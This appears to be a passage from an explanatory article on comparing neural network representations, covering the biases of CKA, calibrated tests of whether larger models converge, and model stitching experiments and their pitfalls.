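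Another problem is that two networks can solve a task in the same way and still get a low similarity score. In a 2019 study, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained thousands of recurrent networks, with several architectures, on three simple tasks, such as remembering the latest signal on each of three channels. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and carries its activations forward, so one can study how its state moves over time. Similarity scores such as CCA varied with the architecture, but the networks' dynamics, such as the states in which they settled and the transitions between those states, were often the same across architectures.

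Each of these tests relies on its own idea of which networks should count as similar. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) built a benchmark from six such ideas and used it to test 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its tests check whether a measure's scores follow differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three use groups of networks whose training differed in a known way: some had randomized labels, some had images or texts with a planted clue to the answer, and some had altered copies of the training data. A good measure should rate networks within a group as more alike than networks from different groups. The sixth test checks whether layers further apart in a network get lower scores. The benchmark doesn't settle which of these ideas is right, and Klabunde, Wald and colleagues stress that no general ground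 truth exists.

The choice of score might matter less for some networks. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that if two networks match up to a linear map in two adjacent layers, and the task uses every neuron in the lower layer, then the individual neurons in that layer also match. Ordinary networks usually have more neurons than the task needs, which may be why Li and colleagues found so many neurons with no match.

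### The score that unrelated layers get

Unlike CCA, CKA doesn't fail completely when neurons outnumber inputs, but its scores are still too high. CKA compares each layer's table of similarities between inputs. Every input is perfectly similar to itself, so the diagonal of each table has large positive entries. If a layer has many unrelated neurons, different inputs have little in common, and the diagonal entries are much larger than the rest. Two such tables look alike even if the layers are unrelated.

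For random activations, Murphy and colleagues give an approximation that, for two layers with p neurons each and n inputs, simplifies to

CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1).

With 512 neurons, this is about 0.05 for 10,000 inputs and 0.34 for 1,000. With ten times as many neurons as inputs, it is about 0.91. Murphy and colleagues confirmed the effect by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons with others that had 10 to 250,000 neurons. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of neurons.

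They also compared image networks with recordings of people's brains. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images barely changed ordinary CKA, but debiased CKA fell to zero. The debiased version, which Kornblith and colleagues added in an update to their paper, leaves out the diagonals and corrects the remaining sums, and it can be negative. On the unshuffled data, it showed a small similarity for brain scans and none for magnetic recordings.

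Real neurons are correlated, so what matters is a layer's effective number of directions rather than its number of neurons. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all ways of shuffling the inputs of one layer:

√(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1), with PR = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i².

The participation ratio (PR) equals the number of directions if all have the same variance, and is close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance. PR is 2 for layer A and 1.46 for layer D. The average CKA between these two layers over shuffles is 0.57, well above their actual CKA of 0.16. A and C have a CKA of 0.71, but so do two thirds of the shuffles. For D and E, the pair whose canonical correlations were all 1, CKA is 0.55 and the average over shuffles is 0.59. Four images are far too few for CKA to show that two layers are related.

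Inflation of this kind may explain a puzzling result in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025), which compared how the language model DeepSeek-V3 represents English sentences and their Italian translations. When the activations for the last 20 tokens were joined into one list, which multiplies the number of neurons by 20, CKA was very high in the first layers, while two other measures showed little similarity there. When the activations were averaged over the 20 tokens instead, the three measures gave compatible results.

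The debiased version doesn't remove the error entirely. In *Centered Kernel Distance* (November 2026), Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues proved that CKA has no unbiased estimator, meaning that no formula applied to a sample of inputs and neurons gives the true value on average in every case. Even with unbiased estimates of the numerator and of the terms under the root in the denominator, the ratio is still biased. For example, if an estimate of a denominator is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, it averages 1, but 1 divided by it averages about 1.33.

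Xiong and colleagues study a distance that avoids the division. It adds each layer's comparison with itself and subtracts twice the comparison between the layers. Its square has an unbiased estimator, whose error shrinks as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. But unlike CKA, the distance changes when all of one layer's activations double.

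### Do larger models converge?

These corrections became important in a debate about much larger models. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if some models learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. One can test it by giving pictures to image models and their captions to language models, then checking whether the models' representations are more similar when the models are more capable.

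Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out two reasons why the similarity score might grow with model size even if the representations don't become more alike. Larger models have wider layers, which raises the score expected by chance. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers, which rises by chance as the number of pairs grows.

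Their remedy was a null baseline. They shuffled the captions many times, found the highest score over all layer pairs each time, and took a threshold τ that only about 5 percent of shuffles exceeded. The calibrated score is

max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0),

so a raw score s of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using 1,024 pictures with captions. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. But the correlation stayed near 0.85 when they measured the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that was the same in both models. The share expected by chance is only 10/1,023, however wide the layers are. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together, but found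 little evidence of convergence in the overall geometry.

In September 2026, You and colleagues replied that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. So they added a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The share of links two models had in common also grew with the models' size, and was above chance for all 204 pairs. When they required the lengths of the links to match closely, only about 5.5 percent of the agreement remained.

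A month later, Shi and colleagues questioned both studies. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 percent of the links that two models shared. Comparing trees is therefore mostly another way to compare nearest neighbours, and is weaker evidence of global agreement than it appears.

Their objection to Gröger and colleagues concerns the threshold. For CKA, the chance level differs between layers, and the threshold for the highest score follows the layer pair with the highest chance level, even if the highest score comes from another pair. A single layer with many effective directions can thus lower a large model's calibrated score. Shi and colleagues measured how closely CKA followed size in four families of language models, where 1 means that it rose with every step up in size:

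| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead compared layers at a fixed depth and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its direction in all four families. Calibration also barely changed the trend in debiased CKA, whose chance level is zero in every layer. Whether models converge globally is therefore still open. The evidence is limited for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, which come in only three sizes each here, too few for a significant trend. For BLOOMZ, scaling the activations differently reversed the trend at middle depth for both CKA and nearest neighbours.

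Agreement on nearest neighbours also depends on the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues found that the shared portion of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 9.1 percent with 256 images to 0.85 percent with 16,384. The ten nearest neighbours are much closer together in the larger set, so it tests agreement on finer distinctions. Chance agreement fell even faster, from 3.9 to 0.06 percent, so agreement relative to chance rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times.

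## Swapping layers between networks: model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation, which none of the scores so far does. It joins the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another through a small stitching layer, and measures how well the combination performs the task. The weights of both networks stay frozen. Only the stitching layer is trained, to convert the first network's activations into a form that the second can use.

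Let B≤ℓ be the lower part of network B, up to layer ℓ, A>ℓ the part of network A above layer ℓ, and s the stitching layer. The stitching penalty is

min over s of L(A>ℓ ∘ s ∘ B≤ℓ) − L(A),

where L is the error on the task and ∘ means that the part on the left takes its input from the part on the right. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that replacing A's lower layers costs 3 points of accuracy. The penalty is negative if B's layers improve A.

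The minimum is over all stitching layers of a permitted kind, usually linear ones. In a convolutional network, a linear stitch mixes the channels with the same weights at every position in the image, so it can't move information from one position to another. Researchers find s by gradient descent on the training images and measure the penalty on test images. A high penalty can also mean that gradient descent failed to find a good stitch.

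### The first stitched networks

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), which they presented at a conference in 2015. They replaced the lower layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet with layers from three similar networks, one trained on ImageNet, one on Places, and one on a mixture of the two. When they joined the parts without a trained stitch, top-1 error was above 99 percent. The table gives the error with a trained stitch. The original AlexNet's error was 43 percent.

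| Layers replaced up to | From an ImageNet network | From a Places network | From a network trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| conv2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| conv3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| conv4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| conv5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

The first two layers were nearly interchangeable regardless of what the network was trained on. At higher layers, the Places network fitted much less well. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that conv1 and conv2 are generic, while conv5 is more specific to the task. Even the worst combination did far better than random guessing among 1,000 categories.

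### Snowflakes and Anna Karenina

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used stitching to choose between two extreme scenarios for how networks train. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network has its own internal representations, incompatible with those of the others. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, all successful networks have roughly the same representations. If the second scenario is right, networks should be able to swap layers with little loss in performance, and layers from a better network should improve a weaker one.

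Bansal and colleagues first stitched pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed in random initialization. The pairs included ResNets of several widths and depths, a small convolutional network and a Vision Transformer, which takes image patches as input. The penalty was at most 3 percentage points at every layer. They call two networks of the same architecture stitching-connected if their layers can be swapped at any depth with a low penalty, and they conjecture that almost any two networks from the same training procedure are stitching-connected.

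Next they compared ordinary supervised networks with self-supervised ones, which learn their representations from unlabelled images and use labels only to train a final linear classifier. On ImageNet the penalty was at most 5 points. They also tested poorer labels, training some networks only to tell animals from objects and others with 10 or 50 percent of the labels replaced by random ones. The lower half of these networks' layers worked about as well in a standard CIFAR-10 network as its own lower half. Stitching failed only when all the labels were random.

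The second prediction held too. Lower layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. Layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, but not the other way round.

Bansal and colleagues also stitched an untrained network into a trained one to check that the stitch itself wasn't doing the learning. The penalty was high in the upper layers but low in the early ones. This weakens the evidence from early layers, including Lenc and Vedaldi's result for conv1, because even an untrained network can produce a low penalty there. The results for middle and upper layers are more informative.

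### The case against CKA

Bansal and colleagues argued that stitching is a better tool than CKA. On CIFAR-10, CKA between a supervised network and one trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. CKA between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images fell as low as 0, yet stitching layers from the 25,000-image network into the 5,000-image network improved the latter.

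They gave several reasons for the difference. CKA counts every neuron that varies, even if the layers above don't use it, so adding 1,000 neurons with random activations would lower the score. A stitch can give those neurons a weight of zero. CKA also gives the same score in both directions, so it can show that two representations differ but not that one is better. Shuffling the positions in every image's activations in the same way doesn't change the score either, because this is a rotation. But it destroys the spatial layout that convolutional layers depend on, and a stitch that works position by position can't undo the shuffle.

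The four small layers from earlier show the first two differences. To replace A (neurons a and b) with D (neurons a, b and 3c), a stitch passes on a and b and drops the third neuron. The upper part of A's network then receives exactly its usual input, so the penalty is zero, even though CKA between A and D is only 0.16.

Stitching in the other direction, from A to D, can fail. Suppose D's upper part uses the sign of the third neuron to separate images 1 and 4 from images 2 and 3, the task on which every linear readout of A failed earlier. A linear stitch from A can give that neuron only a value of the form ua + vb + k, where u, v and k are constants. The values on images 1 and 4 add up to 2k, and so do the values on images 2 and 3, so they can't be positive for the first pair and negative for the second. At best, the stitched network gets three of the four images right, a penalty of 25 points.

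A stitch that could multiply a by b would get all four right, so the penalty would be zero, but only because the stitch had computed what A lacks. Bansal and colleagues therefore kept the stitch linear. They also showed that retraining all the upper layers instead of a stitch, which allows much more freedom, could fail to distinguish a trained lower part from an untrained one.

Because penalties can differ so much by direction, Almudévar and Ortega argue that two layers count as functionally similar only if stitches work in both directions. They trained stitches in both directions for 12,459 pairs of layers. Many pairs gave similar results both ways, but a substantial number were strongly asymmetric.

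The same experiments help to reconcile stitching with similarity scores. When a linear map could reconstruct each layer's activations almost perfectly from the other's, stitching nearly always kept more than 95 percent of the original accuracy. But stitching also often worked when reconstruction was poor. Consistent with this pattern, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on the error after stitching from kernel alignment, a score closely related to CKA. So the low CKA scores that Bansal and colleagues found may reflect real differences between the networks that didn't affect how well they classified ten kinds of object. A finer task can reveal such differences. On CIFAR-100, Almudévar and Ortega found that the same layers were more interchangeable for sorting images into 20 broad categories than into the full 100.

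### Matching activations or matching answers

One can also find a stitch without using the task. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) compared this approach, called direct matching, with task loss matching, which Bansal and colleagues used. Direct matching uses the linear map that best predicts one network's activations from the other's, like Li and colleagues' map but without the penalty. It has an exact solution and needs no labels. Task loss matching trains the stitch to make the stitched network's final answers as good as possible.

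For ResNets on CIFAR-10, task loss matching kept nearly all of the original accuracy at most layers, while direct matching failed badly at several. Task loss matching was most reliable when it started from the direct matching solution, since random starting weights sometimes led to poor stitches. This strengthens the suspicion that poor training caused some of the high errors Li and colleagues found in upper layers.

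Csiszárik and colleagues then tracked CKA between the stitch's output and the activations it replaced. CKA fell as training improved the stitched network's answers. They also stitched a network to itself, starting with a stitch that changed nothing, and trained the stitch to lower CKA while keeping the answers correct. CKA dropped below 0.7 with accuracy essentially unchanged, whereas successful stitches between different ResNets averaged 0.92.

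They took these results as a warning about similarity scores. But the results also raise a doubt about stitching, because a network's upper layers can evidently give the right answers even when their input is quite unlike what they normally receive.

### Late layers in early positions

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and stitched every layer of each into every layer of the others, resizing the activations where necessary. A layer could replace almost any layer at the same relative depth or earlier, often with accuracy near 90 percent. The researchers had expected each layer to fit only one or two others at a similar depth. Stitching an early layer into a late position worked much less well. Untrained networks gave low accuracy almost everywhere, so the stitches were not powerful enough to solve the task alone.

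Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. Late layers might still contain everything the receiving network needs, which for this task is only the object's category. Or the stitch might be "hacking" the receiving network by producing unrealistic activations that happen to lead to the right answer. To test the second explanation, they measured how far the stitch's output was from the expected activations, and compared this with stitches trained to match those activations. The task-trained stitches were usually further off, but the difference was too small for the researchers to conclude that hacking was likely.

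Balogh and Jelasity (2024) provided stronger evidence in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNets and ten Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10, along with separate detectors for unusual activations in each layer. The detectors could usually distinguish the output of a task-trained stitch from the layer's normal activations, often perfectly. In some cases, they could do so even when the stitch joined a layer to itself and initially changed nothing.

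They also tested how often each method picked a layer as most similar to itself, and how often it picked the corresponding layer in another network:

| Method | Itself, ResNet | Itself, Transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, by remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
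| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Some failures of task loss matching may be near-ties, where many layers give a stitched network close to its original accuracy and tiny differences determine which layer ranks first. The unusual activations are a more serious problem because they show that the stitch often succeeds without reproducing the representation it replaces.

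Balogh and Jelasity recommend using direct matching and then checking the stitched network's accuracy. In a test modelled on Ding and colleagues', they deleted directions from ResNet layers on CIFAR-10 and compared each measure with the drop in a linear classifier's accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.92 for direct matching and 0.72 for CKA. They still consider task loss matching suitable for showing that two representations are *not* similar, since a failure despite so much freedom should be evidence of a difference.

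In large models, a failed stitch may not mean that the representations are incompatible. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, stitched DINOv2, which learned from images alone, into SigLIP 2, which learned from images and text. They cut both models after the second of 24 layers and tested the result on fMoW, an image-classification dataset. When they trained the stitch only on the task (task loss matching), accuracy was 25.1 percent, compared with 53.5 percent for a linear classifier on SigLIP 2's own output. When they first trained it to reproduce SigLIP 2's final features and then trained it on the task, accuracy rose to 51.7 percent, so most of the apparent incompatibility had come from how the stitch was trained.

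Direct matching made the activations at the cut very similar, but small remaining errors could grow as they passed through the frozen layers above, leaving the final features much further apart. With the two-stage training, stitches at higher layers beat linear classifiers on both original models. Mai and colleagues used a small nonlinear network as the stitch, which could adapt the features to the new task by itself, so as a control they put the same kind of stitch inside each model alone. The combined models still did better, so the two models seem to supply partly different information. Successful stitching here is evidence that the representations are compatible, but not that they are the same.

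### Stitching networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that stitching can make two networks appear to represent images in the same way even when they base their answers on different parts of the image. They placed handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit. One network had learned to use the digit and ignore the colour, and the other had learned the reverse. With stitches trained on images in which the colours matched the digits, the colour network's lower layers could replace the digit network's at every depth they tried, and the stitched network was more accurate than the original digit network.

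The colour network's layers might still have carried some information about the digit's shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues stitched a network trained on plain patches of colour into one trained on greyscale digits. They trained and tested the stitch on colour patches, each labelled with a digit. Accuracy was 100 percent at every depth, compared with the digit network's 99 percent on digits.

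They then replaced the first network with random vectors clustered around one centre per category, and stitched these into a network trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was below 5 percent at the two lowest stitching positions, but 96.6 percent at the third and 100 percent at the three highest. The network's own accuracy on ImageNet was 76.1 percent.

Smith and colleagues suggest that these stitches work because the inputs from each category are already grouped together, so the stitch only has to move each group to where the upper layers give the desired answer. They even stitched a digit network to itself so that it labelled each 7 as an 8, each 8 as a 9, and so on. Accuracy fell when they spread the random vectors further from their centres. Stitching still failed in some cases, such as between a network trained on images with altered textures and an ordinary ImageNet network, where accuracy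 reached only 49 percent.

The experiments with colour patches and random vectors go beyond Bansal and colleagues' method, which trains the stitch on the receiving network's own task. The experiment with matched digits and colours stays within that method and challenges their conclusion more directly. Smith and colleagues also question whether a gain in accuracy means that one representation is better. At some depths, digit layers improved the colour network and colour layers improved the digit network, but the two representations can't each be better than the other. This objection applies less to Bansal and colleagues' width experiments, because accuracy improved in only one direction.

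Almudévar and Ortega's account of usable information makes these results less surprising. They prove that the penalty equals the usable information about the labels that the receiving network's own layer adds to the supplying layer, provided the penalty is measured by prediction loss instead of error rate and negative values count as zero. Information is usable here if the receiving network's upper part can read it out, with or without a permitted stitch in front. This definition doesn't depend on where in the input the information came from, so a random vector that reveals an image's category can be as good as a detailed representation.

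### Testing what the networks ignore

Any fix must take the input into account again. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, do this by looking at which inputs the networks treat as the same. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until it produces almost the same activations as the image in the network that supplies the lower layers. They then train the stitch on these synthetic inputs, using the receiving network's responses to them as the target. If the receiving network also treats each synthetic input like the original image, the stitch should work on ordinary images. But if it relies on something the first network ignores, it responds differently to the synthetic input and the original, and the stitch learns the wrong conversion.

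They tested this with CIFAR-10 images that contained a planted pixel whose colour revealed the category. Ordinary stitching suggested that a network relying on the pixel was very similar to a standard network in the deep layers. With the synthetic inputs, agreement quickly fell to chance. It fell less for a self-supervised network, and least for a standard network with a different random initialization.

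Athanasiadis and colleagues also tested the method on cues that neither network had learned. They stitched a network trained on ImageNet categories into a CIFAR-10 network, using images with planted pixels. Ordinary stitches learned to exploit the pixels, but stitches trained on synthetic inputs mostly didn't.

However, the synthetic inputs start as noise, and two networks could respond to them differently while relying on the same features in real photographs. Under the new test, networks trained on adversarial examples (images slightly altered to cause mistakes) were more similar to each other than ordinary networks were. A low score between ordinary networks may therefore partly reflect their odd responses to unnatural inputs. Athanasiadis and colleagues also found no single best target for training the stitch. Matching the receiving network's final outputs generally gave the highest similarity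 in Transformers, but left more room for exploiting unfamiliar cues. They tested only image classifiers and had no independent standard of similarity for judging which version is right.
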